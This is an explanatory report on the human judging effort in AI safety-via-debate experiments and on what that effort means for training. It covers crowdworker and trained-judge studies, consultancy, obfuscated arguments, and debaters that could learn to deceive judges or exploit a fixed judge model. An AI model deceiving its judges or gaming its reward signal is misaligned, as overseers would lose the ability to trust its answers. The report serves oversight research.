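# How much human judging effort AI debate experiments take, and what that means for training

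## What the judge does in a debate experiment and how the effort is counted

AI safety via debate, or debate, is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters defend opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. In the original proposal, the debaters are AI systems and the judge is a person. Researchers have since run debates with human judges to test whether the judges reach the right answer. The amount of people's time this takes affects whether human judging can be used only to measure whether debate works, or also to supply the rewards from which an AI system learns.

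### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two AI agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so an agent trained on the verdicts learns to convince the judge.

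The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, a lie gives the opponent an easy win, and the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. If it doesn't, training could produce good liars. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument without surveying every destination or passport rule. If both agents are strong and choose their best replies, its outcome is evidence of how the other lines would have ended.

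Experiments are needed to test whether the claim is true of human judges. Language models in 2018 could not sustain a debate in ordinary prose, so Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested that people play the debaters too. They wrote that in a suitable task, the experimenters know the right answer but the judge does not, the wrong answer is plausible, and the full case for the right answer is too long to fit into the debate. The task must also have enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically significant result, which Irving and Askell expected to be hard because researchers would want to compare many variants of the procedure.

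Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) observe in *Debate is efficient with your time* that earlier theory had established which problems debate can solve but had not analysed how much human oversight it requires. They measure this effort as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide correctly. In one of their constructions, a debater writes out every step of a computation, the opponent points to a single step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with *s* steps (strictly, gates in a circuit), the judge reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. This is encouraging, but a person deciding between two accounts of a story usually reads and weighs every paragraph. The theory gives no rate for converting bits into reading time, so that time has to be measured in experiments.

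### One judgment, step by step

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes the judge's task in detail. The human debaters had read a short story that the judges had not.

The judge first reads a question about the story and two possible answers, then records a prior belief, normally close to 50% for each answer. Both debaters write opening statements at the same time. Each statement can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story, and the software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge knows they are verbatim. The judge reads both statements, writes a comment or a question, and gives a new probability, say 70% for the first answer. The judge then either asks for another round or stops, which makes the current probability the final decision. In this report, a judgment is one final decision on one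 debate.

The judge decides when to stop and is scored by log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who stops at once on 50% scores −1, and the best possible score is 0. Because of the logarithm, judges maximize their expected score by reporting their real belief. The second term is a small penalty for each extra round. A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure gains from another round if it can be expected to add two percentage points of confidence. Judges still tended to stop too soon. Michael and colleagues suspect this was because another round took time and effort that the score didn't count.

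In an interactive debate, the judge comments between rounds. In a static debate, the debaters finish before the judge begins to read. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran both kinds with language models as debaters, fixing the length at three rounds and at most 900 words. An interactive judge has to wait for the debaters or come back later, so the time between the first and last message is a poor measure of the work done. With human debaters, an interactive debate also requires three people to work at roughly the same time, and Michael and colleagues set aside hours each week for this. A static debate takes the judge one sitting, and any number of judges can read the same transcript.

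### QuALITY and the knowledge gap

The debaters in these experiments are no smarter than the judge. Irving and colleagues had proposed giving debaters information that the judge cannot see, as a substitute for superior intelligence. Researchers call this design information-asymmetric, and most studies with human judges create the asymmetry using QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions.

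Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) made the *QuALITY* dataset to test whether language models could understand long documents. They hired 22 writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, to read whole texts and write ten multiple-choice questions on each. For each question, five annotators had 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for a keyword, then five more seconds to answer. Another three or five annotators read the whole text and answered without a time limit. After removing ambiguous and unanswerable questions, Pang and colleagues had 6,737 questions on 381 texts averaging 5,159 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On 3,360 of these questions, most of the timed annotators chose a wrong answer. Debate researchers draw on this hard subset.

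The length of the texts creates the gap. Bowman's slides on this line of research, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, put the reading time at tens of minutes per story. Under the limits Michael and colleagues set, the two debaters together could quote only about 1.8% of an average story in a round. Of the four answers to each question, the experimenters kept the right one and the wrong one that Pang's annotators had most often marked as the best distractor. The stories were science fiction, so general knowledge didn't help the judges, who began 91% of debates by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

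The same design requires judges who don't know the story. Someone who has judged one debate about a story has read quotations from it and two rival accounts of its plot, and may have learned the right answer. What they learned from the first debate might then help them reach a correct verdict on a second question about that story. Michael and colleagues therefore let each participant judge only one question per story, and Khan and colleagues also used each story once.

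This limits how many questions one person can judge. The Project Gutenberg fiction that both teams used includes 204 stories for which Pang and colleagues have published the answers. Those stories come with 1,929 hard questions, but a single judge can decide at most 204 of them, one per story. Khan and colleagues' pool of 200 questions for human judges was already close to that limit. Recruiting more judges increases the total number of judgments, but the number of stories stays the same.

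### Consultancy

A judge might reach as many correct verdicts by questioning one informed person as by judging a debate. To test whether the argument between debaters helps, Michael and colleagues introduced a comparison condition called consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single expert. The expert argues for one of the two answers, which is correct half the time. The judge knows these odds, but there is no opposing debater to point out a lie.

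They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model may learn only to sound truthful. To keep the amount of material equal, Michael and colleagues let the consultant write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater. Khan and colleagues likewise allowed 300 words for a consultant's argument and 150 for a debater's.

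A study that compares debate with consultancy needs a second set of judgments. Nobody may judge a story twice, so a judge who has decided a consultancy about a story cannot judge any debate about it.

### Five measures of effort

The simplest measure of effort is the number of judges, which depends on whether one counts everyone recruited or only those retained. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people and kept 21 after a training phase and a test. A second measure is the number of judgments, which also depends on what one includes. The same study collected 6,476, of which 953 belong to the final test phase. Other measures are the number of distinct questions, the judging time (the minutes a judge spends on one judgment), and the total person-hours worked by judges, debaters and organisers.

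Judging time is the easiest of these to misread, because researchers may report a time limit, an observed time or the hours they paid for. In an invented study, ten judges each read the same twelve static debates, making 120 judgments, with a limit of 15 minutes per debate. The median time is 6 minutes, and some slow readings raise the mean to 8. The organisers pay each judge for four hours, including training and breaks, and pay an hour's wages to each of five applicants who fail the screening test.

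| Basis of the count | Total hours | Minutes per judgment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time limit (120 × 15 minutes) | 30 | 15 |
| Observed median (120 × 6 minutes) | 12 | 6 |
| Observed mean (120 × 8 minutes) | 16 | 8 |
| Paid hours (10 × 4, plus 5 × 1) | 45 | 22.5 |

All four rows describe the same study. The limit is only a maximum. The median describes a typical judgment, but multiplying it by the number of judgments underestimates the total time when a few run long. Multiplying the mean instead gives the hours actually spent judging. The paid hours are closest to what someone repeating the study would have to budget for judges.

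Timed minutes can understate how long judging takes. In the hurried test that Pang and colleagues ran, each task had ten questions at 45 seconds each, or seven and a half minutes of timed work. They estimated from a survey of the workers that a task took 11 to 12 minutes, presumably in part because the timer did not run while people read the question. Average pay of $3.28 per task comes to a little over $17 an hour based on the survey estimate, or about $26 based on the timed minutes.

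Human debaters can spend more hours on an experiment than the judges do. If people had written the twelve debates in the invented study, and each of the two debaters had spent 40 minutes per debate, that would have added 16 hours. If the debates had been interactive, with a separate one for each judgment, the debaters would have spent 160 hours. Using language models as debaters removes this labour, but people still have to build and run the experiment. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to their final results, which they attribute to the complexity of the design, engineering and logistics.

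The number of distinct questions also matters, because judgments of the same question can all be wrong together. The 120 judgments in the example cover only twelve questions. Suppose the honest debater found the decisive passage in nine of the twelve debates and missed it in three, and all ten judges followed the better argument each time. Accuracy would be 75%. If one more story had happened to be difficult, ten verdicts would have changed and accuracy would have been 67%. With 120 different questions, each judged once, one more difficult question would lower accuracy by less than a percentage point. Collecting ten judgments of one question is useful for measuring how much judges agree on it, but provides much less evidence about how well debate would work on other questions.

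Michael and colleagues sometimes held several debates on one question, and they found no clear sign that the choice of question determined the outcome. This is only weak evidence that verdicts don't cluster in the static case, because they averaged about one and a half human debates per question and each debate was new. Ten readers of one transcript would all be affected by the same lucky quotations and missed arguments.

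### Evaluation signal and training signal

Researchers can use judgments as an evaluation signal, to measure how well a procedure or model does, for instance by comparing how often judges reach the right answer with debate and with consultancy. They can also use judgments, or predictions of them, as a training signal, in the form of rewards or labels that change a model. Bowman's slides describe training debaters by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The reward is the judge's confidence in a debater's answer.

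Training usually requires many more judgments than evaluation. An evaluation estimates a few percentages, and once these are precise enough for the comparison being made, further judgments add little. Training has no such early stopping point because the model plays debate after debate, and each one needs a verdict. Many verdicts are also needed because each one identifies only the winner, not which of the many choices in the arguments contributed to the win.

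Verdicts used for training also go out of date. A debater that has learned from the first thousand verdicts argues differently from the debater that was judged, and it may have found a rhetorical trick that no judge has seen. Irving and Askell make the general point that the questions put to people have to change as a system learns new behaviour, because a model of human judgment is accurate only where it has relevant data. Evaluations go out of date too, but repeating one takes a single new batch of judgments, while training needs a continuing supply.

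In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that "human time is expensive" and proposed training a second model to predict the human verdict and judge most debates. If judging is easier than debating, this predictor can be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data, and researchers can check it by showing the same debates to people. Irving and colleagues still worried that a method dependent on human input might lose out to training in simulated environments, where feedback comes faster. Researchers also still need human judges after they train the predictor. Michael and colleagues, in their plan for training debaters, call for continual human judgments as the debaters improve, because a debater rewarded by a fixed model can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

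## Crowdworkers judging short debates against the clock

One way to limit the effort of human judging is to pay crowdworkers, people who do short tasks online, to judge short debates under a time limit. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tried this with questions from a draft version of QuALITY. Judges could open the story for only 90 seconds, far too little time to read it through, so the debaters had the advantage of having had time to read it. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022) described the aim as getting reliable answers from people who had not read the whole story.

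### A single round of arguments

The debates were static and had one turn. For each question, the experimenters kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Two writers who had read the story each argued for a different answer in at most 500 characters and picked one to three quotations, or snippets, of at most 250 characters each. They worked independently, so neither argument replied to the other.

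The judge read the question and the two answers without a time limit, then started a 90-second timer. In the passage condition, the judge then saw only the story. In the passage-and-snippet condition, the judge also saw the snippets for each answer, and clicking on one scrolled the story to the place it came from. In the full condition, the judge saw the two arguments as well. When the timer ran out, this material disappeared and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose. Choosing nothing counted as a wrong answer. After each task, the judge learned whether the answer was right.

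Three workers judged each question in each condition, and nobody judged the same question in more than one condition. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much the snippets helped, and comparing the passage-and-snippet condition with the full condition shows what the arguments added.

### Recruitment, pay and hours

Parrish and colleagues recruited two groups of judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first was a pilot group that judged the arguments while the writers were still producing them. To join, 140 people took a test with a 3,500-word text and 15 questions, and 77 passed by scoring above 85%. A second test, with timed judging tasks, reduced the group to 57, and 55 of them took part. Five pilot judges decided each question, and the writers earned a bonus for every judge they convinced.

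For the main study, 400 people took a shorter test of eight to ten minutes. Of these, 249 scored above the 90% threshold, and 194 went on to judge. The testing alone took about 60 person-hours. Roughly one task in ten was a catch trial, which an attentive worker could answer easily within the time limit. In the conditions with snippets, for example, the wrong answer in a catch trial came with material from a different question. Workers who scored below 60% on these trials could not continue, which excluded 6.2% of workers.

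The judges earned 15 cents per task and another 40 cents for each right answer. At 90 seconds per task and 65% accuracy, this comes to $16.40 an hour. Parrish and colleagues chose a low base rate and a large bonus to discourage guessing. But with only two answers to choose from, a worker who guesses can expect 35 cents per task, compared with about 44 cents for one who is right 72% of the time. The extra nine cents is a small reward for a minute of careful reading, so the catch trials may have done more than the bonus to keep people attentive.

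Parrish and colleagues do not state the total number of judgments, but their released data cover 1,472 questions. Three judgments of each question in each of three conditions would make about 13,200. After starting the timer, the median worker took 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 seconds with snippets and 57 seconds with snippets and arguments. That averages one minute per judgment, or about 220 hours in total, plus the time workers spent reading the questions beforehand. Workers had at most two minutes per judgment, which limits the error from using medians instead of means. At 44 cents each, the judgments would have cost a little under $6,000 before any platform fees.

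Writing the arguments took about as much work as judging them. Parrish and colleagues estimate that a writer needed an hour to read each story and write about 14 arguments. At that rate, the 2,944 arguments in the release took the 14 writers somewhat over 200 hours, and they earned $21.04 an hour on average. Faster judging would therefore have saved at most about half of the labour.

### What the arguments added

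Parrish and colleagues used a wrong answer if most of the hurried readers in the QuALITY project had chosen it, if most of the people who had read the whole story had named it the best distractor, or if both were true. They report the judges' accuracy separately for each case.

| Grounds for picking the wrong answer | Passage | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
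| Hurried readers chose it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Full readers called it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

In every row, judges did best with snippets and no arguments. The snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over the passage alone, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had no clear effect. If the estimate of about 4,400 judgments per condition is right, the overall difference between two conditions has a margin of error of about two points, or about three if the judges of each question always agreed with one another. The arguments may therefore have slightly reduced accuracy, but the study would very probably have detected a benefit of five points.

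In a survey of 91 workers, 51 reported using the arguments. Another 21 had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading, and the remaining replies were unclear. Workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference.

The debaters also chose the snippets, with each side picking the quotations that best supported its answer. In the later studies, quoting the story is part of debating. The null result is about whether 500 characters of persuasion help a judge who already has both sides' evidence and can read the surrounding text.

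### A second round and a five-minute limit

One possible explanation is that the judges never saw either argument challenged. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by paying new writers to answer the existing arguments. Each counter-argument attacked one side's case and could add more snippets.

They also recruited different judges on Upwork, a freelance marketplace where they expected people to be more likely to finish a whole batch of tasks. They had each of the 144 applicants submit two short pieces of writing, hired 32 for a pilot, and then kept the 16 who performed best.

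In the pilot, a judge answered each question three times. The first answer followed the opening material and the second followed the counter-arguments, both without a time limit and without the story. Before the third answer, the judge could open the story for up to five minutes. (Some judges saw only the snippets from each round.) Parrish and colleagues call each of these answers a judgment, although only the last is a final decision. These are the times of the 16 judges they kept:

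| Answer | New material | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | Opening arguments and snippets | 49 s | 73 s | 101 s |
| Second | Counter-arguments and snippets | 35 s | 56 s | 82 s |
| Third | The story | 54 s | 117 s | 195 s |

The medians add up to 246 seconds, or just over four minutes, for a complete debate. This total is rough because the median of a sum can differ from the sum of the medians. Suppose three judges spend 40, 70 and 100 seconds on their first answer and 90, 30 and 50 seconds on their second. The medians are 70 and 50 seconds, which add up to 120. But the judges' totals are 130, 100 and 150 seconds, so the median total is 130.

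In the main experiment, judges could open the story from the beginning, so their first answer combined the reading that the pilot had split between its first and third stages. To leave enough time for longer and harder questions, Parrish and colleagues added the upper-quartile times for those two stages instead of the medians. This gave 101 + 195 = 296 seconds, which they rounded to five minutes. The limit applied to each answer. Judges answered each question once before and once after the counter-arguments, so they could spend up to ten minutes on one debate.

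Judges answered on a seven-point slider with abstention in the middle. The bonuses at first made it worthwhile to abstain unless one was at least 60% sure. The judges turned out to be more confident than Parrish and colleagues had expected, and some wrote in a survey that they did not like to appear indecisive. The experimenters then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid better below 75%. The final answers, after the counter-arguments, came out as follows:

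| Abstaining pays below | Material besides the story | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Excluding abstentions, judges under the first bonus rule were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them. Under the second rule, they were right 83% of the time with or without arguments. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the arguments under either rule. The second round didn't clearly help either. Under the stricter rule, the share of right answers rose from 60.6% to 64.7% after judges read the counter-arguments, but it also rose from 63.3% to 66.7% among judges who saw only the additional snippets.

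This evidence is weaker than the size of the first study might suggest. Parrish and colleagues do not state how many debates the 16 people judged, and the degrees of freedom in one of their tests imply that it compared only 13 judges. A test with so few judges can easily miss a difference of a few points.

Poor writing does not obviously explain the result. The researchers read four of the stories and rated everything the writers produced about them. Arguments and counter-arguments for both right and wrong answers averaged above 7 out of 10, and at least 85% of the counter-arguments clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack.

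### Whether more time would have helped

Judges in the single-turn study seem to have rushed. Two arguments of 500 characters each total roughly 170 words, which take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. Yet the median judge who had arguments took only three seconds longer than the median judge who had just the snippets. Either many judges skimmed the arguments, or they spent less time on the story and the snippets in order to read them. Bowman later commented that single-turn debate probably needs "an extremely careful judge", which the time limit didn't quite allow.

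Parrish and colleagues had tried different time limits with the pilot group. They began with 60 seconds, which several workers said was too short to read the arguments. In the second round, they allowed 90 seconds for half of the questions, and accuracy rose only very slightly. In the third, they allowed 120 seconds for half and 90 for the rest. They describe this last comparison somewhat inconsistently, reporting slightly lower accuracy at 120 seconds in the discussion but a gain from longer limits in the appendix. According to the appendix, the gain was largest when judges had only the passage. They infer that reading time was not what held judges back when they had arguments.

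This inference is reasonable for limits between one and two minutes but weak for longer ones. A higher limit also doesn't make people read for longer. Workers paid by the task have a reason to finish quickly, and in the main study most submitted before the 90 seconds were up. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that people may have rushed as much at 120 seconds as at 60. They also found no correlation between a worker's average time and accuracy, but this compares different people, and slow readers may need the extra time just to do as well as the others.

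The two-turn study provides better evidence that the time limit was not the only problem. Its limit was more than three times as long and was based on observations of people reading the arguments without being rushed. The judges were also selected from people who had done well in the pilot. Even so, they were no more accurate with arguments than without.

Michael and colleagues offered a different explanation in 2023. Judges in both studies could look at the story, and they may have learned more by skimming it than from the debaters. If so, they had little reason to pay attention to the debate. Michael and colleagues say the limit was 90 seconds in both studies, but that is true only of the first. Their objection is stronger for the second, where the limit was five minutes, because that is enough time to follow up every snippet and search the story for names and phrases from the question.

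The single-turn results fit this explanation. Given only 90 seconds of access to the story, judges were right 62% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanation would also account for why longer limits in the pilot helped most in the passage condition. Extra time in these experiments gave judges longer with the story as well as the debate, so it could improve their answers without making the debaters more useful, and could even make the debaters less useful.

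A better test would hide the story and vary only the time judges have. The two-turn pilot came close, because judges gave two answers before they could open the story, but Parrish and colleagues used it to select judges and set the time limit. Michael and colleagues hid the story from judges and removed the time limit, and their judges were right in 84% of debates between people. Their debates were also interactive and had no fixed length, so the result does not show which change mattered.

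The questions may be part of the difficulty. Some had a plainly false alternative, and the honest writer could point to the sentence that refuted it. Others asked about a story's mood or implications, and the researchers who rated the arguments thought both answers to some of these were defensible. Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments on a short story, commented on Bowman's post that readers often cannot say which words gave them the impression that a text implies something. An honest debater may therefore be unable to show the judge why the right answer is right, even if the judge has more time.

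### What fast judgments can measure

Crowdworkers' judgments take about one minute each and are well suited to detecting large effects and discarding designs that don't work. The single-turn study had enough of them to show that snippets help and that one-turn arguments were unlikely to help substantially under its conditions. Bowman treated the result as a reason to try other designs, and called it a very slight update towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice. After the second study, he was still broadly optimistic about debate, but no longer about this task or about judging with so little time and discussion.

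Fast judgments cannot show how a patient judge would decide when the debate is the only source of information, which is the situation debate is meant for. Collecting more of them would make the percentages more precise without changing what they measure.

The same verdicts would be a poor training signal even at 44 cents each. In the full condition, more than a quarter were wrong, and superficial features influenced the judges. Parrish and colleagues found that ten more words in an argument made judges 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose its answer, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones. Each additional snippet raised that likelihood by 4.2 points. Both effects are small in a single debate, but a model rewarded over many thousands of verdicts could learn to write longer arguments and quote more, whichever answer it was defending.

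## Trained judges in long debates between people

The crowdworkers earned more by finishing quickly, and they could look at the story instead of relying on the debaters. Other researchers have worked with a few committed judges who could take their time. This tests debate more fairly, but each judgment requires far more work, and the debaters probably do most of it.

### Physics questions

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) ran the first of these experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 and describe them in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*. They settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One is to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics and the judges did not, so nobody had to hide a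 text from the judges.

Barnes and colleagues originally planned to have two debaters exchange statements of up to 350 characters and show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk. They dropped this plan partly because the workers tried to finish as fast as possible. They then found better judges and let them question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, "even with very smart and motivated judges who spent ~an hour", about sixty times as long as the crowdworkers in the single-turn study took.

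An hour was not enough because the dishonest debater could dodge a question, pretend to misunderstand it, or steer away from the weak part of the argument. Judges found it hard to keep track of which objections still stood. Barnes and colleagues changed the rules so that each debater supported an answer with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and had another 250 characters for objections to the other side's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest round. Debaters could also question each other outside the main debate and quote the answers later, which gave the debaters more work but took little of the judge's time.

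Barnes and colleagues aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. They report no observed judging times other than the rough figure of an hour, and no totals for debates, judges or person-hours. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for their work, in which they had people play the game strategically and then adjusted the rules to favour honesty. She also said that debate is comparatively easy to try out with people. In a related scheme, different people each answer one part of a question without seeing the rest, so a question with 30 parts needs 30 people, while a debate about the same question needs two debaters and a judge.

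In *Debate update*, a follow-up from the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that even under the new rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument from plausible steps, a few of them false, without either debater being able to say which. They call this an obfuscated argument. Honest arguments could be just as long. Two that they partly wrote out already had 20 to 30 claims each, and the judge would often have needed to be 99% sure about a single claim to decide correctly. A judge could find the false steps by checking every step, but debate is supposed to spare judges from work that grows with the length of the argument.

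### Nineteen participants and 413 sessions

Michael and colleagues went back to questions about stories, where a debater can settle many disputes by quoting a sentence. They didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem there. They recruited 19 people, all employed by New York University at the time, as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team with at least a year of competitive experience. Michael later said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the project had hired half the team. Of the other seven people, six were researchers on the project and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

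From February to August 2023, the participants completed 413 sessions, each ending in one judgment. That is about 14 a week, or 22 per participant. In the AI sessions, GPT-4 was the debater or consultant, and the judge was always human.

| Condition | Sessions | Right verdicts | Mean rounds | Characters per round | Mean score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 1,319 | −0.89 |
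| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 1,004 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 1,188 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 926 | −1.16 |

One of the appendices to the paper counts 155 human debates, but only 154 is consistent with the total of 413.

The judges received a good deal of training during the experiment. After every session, they learned the right answer, and all the participants filled in a form with more than a dozen questions about what had gone well or badly. The group also met regularly to review debates in which the judge had been wrong. To avoid giving anything away, they discussed a story only after every debate about it had finished.

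### Deciding whether to ask for another round

Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour, whatever their score, so another round didn't reduce a judge's pay. The incentive to score well was a leaderboard of average scores. The score is log₂ of the judge's final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 per extra round.

A well-calibrated judge who is 90% sure of answer A and stops now scores log₂ 0.9 = −0.15 if A is right and log₂ 0.1 = −3.32 if A is wrong. The expected score is 0.9 × (−0.15) + 0.1 × (−3.32) = −0.47.

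Suppose the judge has noticed a gap in the case for A and could ask about it. Eight times out of nine, the reply would be convincing and raise the judge's confidence to 95%, and one time in nine it would be evasive and lower it to 50%. The average is still 90%, since otherwise the judge should already have changed the estimate. The expected score is −0.29 at 95% and −1 at 50%, so it averages −0.37 after the reply. Subtracting the 0.05 for the extra round gives −0.42, which is better than the −0.47 expected without asking, so the judge should ask.

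In general, another round is worth its penalty if it is expected to give the judge more than 0.05 bits of information, where one bit settles an even choice between two answers. Human debates gave judges an average of 0.09 bits per round. The other three conditions gave 0.01 or less, so by this measure most of their rounds were not worth holding.

In one of the debates that Michael and colleagues print, an extra round reversed the judge's leaning. The question was why a Russian spy in the story had sold small arms to some Cubans. After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the wrong answer and complained that the honest debater's evidence did not mention arms, although it did. At the next turn, the judge admitted the oversight, writing "not sure where I was mentally last week", and moved to 60% for the right answer. After a third round, the judge was 99% sure and stopped. The judge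 scored about −0.1, but would have scored −1.74 by stopping after the first round.

The judge's remark also shows that this debate ran into a second week, although all three rounds take only a few minutes to read.

Overconfidence, as well as the uncounted effort of another round, may explain why judges tended to stop too soon. Judges who ended a human debate at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. A judge who claims 95% confidence scores −0.29 on average if they are right 95% of the time, which leaves little to gain by going on. If they are right only 88% of the time, they average −0.58, so they have much more to gain from another round than they realize.

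If judges stop early to save effort, experimenters could pay them for accuracy or require a minimum number of rounds. If judges stop early because they are overconfident, they need practice in estimating probabilities, and higher rewards for accuracy might not make them read on.

### How strong the accuracy result is

Michael and colleagues report *p* = 0.04 for the ten-point difference between human debate and human consultancy, so a gap at least this large would appear about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The percentages and the *p*-value fit 130 right verdicts out of 154 for debate and 71 out of 96 for consultancy. On these numbers, the 95% confidence interval for debate's advantage runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. One more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised *p* to about 0.06. Seven months of work therefore produced just enough judgments to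 detect a ten-point difference.

Michael and colleagues also introduced the conditions at different times, adding consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, and the group of participants changed over the months. When they adjusted for differences between individual judges, the result was still significant, but only barely (*p* = 0.049). This adjustment does not remove the effect of practice. When the regular review meetings began, participants were experienced at human debates but still learning how to judge consultancies. This may explain some of the ten points, although consultants were still learning too.

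Accuracy also depended on the judge. The two best judges, who both co-wrote the study, were right in all 36 human debates they decided, while the others were right in about 80% of theirs. Leaving out the two best after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, but hired judges might well do somewhat worse than the overall 84%. Accuracy across all the debates could not be expected to reach 100%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5%, based on the debaters' own ratings of the questions.

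The judges' average scores look worse than their accuracies. Only in human debate did judges beat −1, the score they would have received for stopping immediately at 50% confidence. Michael and colleagues attribute the low scores in the other settings to the penalty for extra rounds. In human consultancies, however, the penalty accounts for at most 0.2 of the average of −1.24, so the score would have been slightly below −1 even without it. A judge who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have scored −0.83 before the penalty. The actual judges scored lower than that because they were very confident in some wrong answers.

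*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues against using accuracy to compare debate with consultancy. It proposes measuring how much better an AI system scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. Suppose the score is the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the AI's answer, and a consultant brings that probability to 80% when arguing for the right answer and 60% when arguing for the wrong one. The consultant then scores log 0.8 − log 0.6 = 0.29 higher by being honest. The judge gives the right answer 80% in the first case and 40% in the second, or 60% on average. In a debate where the judge also gives the right answer 60%, the honest debater scores log 0.6 − log 0.4 = 0.41 higher than the dishonest one. The debate therefore rewards honesty more, even though the judge does equally well in both.

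This objection matters more for training than for evaluation, and it seems to help the case for debate. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, the honest ones must have won about 88% of the time. Dishonest debaters won 16% of the time and honest debaters 84%. Honest participants therefore did about equally well under both methods, but dishonest ones succeeded much less often when an opponent could answer them.

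### Fewer rounds but not much less reading

Michael and colleagues say that debates were 68% as long as consultancies and revealed 61% as much of the story. The 68% matches the ratio of rounds, 2.7 to 4.0. But each debate round contained more text, because the two debaters together used more of their allowance than a consultant did. Multiplying rounds by characters per round gives about 3,560 characters for a debate and 4,020 for a consultancy. On this estimate, the judge of a debate had only about 11% less to read.

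Judges still found consultancies considerably harder, because they could not tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding relevant passages. The review meetings produced a list of tactics. A judge could ask the consultant to extend a quotation, request long quotations from the beginning and end of the story, or argue for the opposite answer and see how the consultant tried to refute it. These tactics take thought and typing. In a debate, much of this work moves from the judge to the second debater, who has a reason to find the missing passage and show it to the judge.

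This is probably a better argument for debate's efficiency than the number of rounds. It also means that debate between people can take more total labour than consultancy but less of the judge's. Michael and colleagues didn't time either, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

### Why judges were wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human session in which the judge chose the wrong answer and recorded the causes. A mistake could have more than one cause. The percentages they report are consistent with 24 mistaken debates and 25 mistaken consultancies.

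| Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

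In debates, judges could have avoided several of these mistakes with more care or patience. Stopping after one round is particularly risky because neither debater has yet answered the other. Stopping right after changing sides is also risky because neither debater has had a chance to respond to the judge's new reasoning. These two causes account for eight of the mistakes, or a third. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring one more round in both situations. If that had corrected all eight verdicts, accuracy would have been about 90%.

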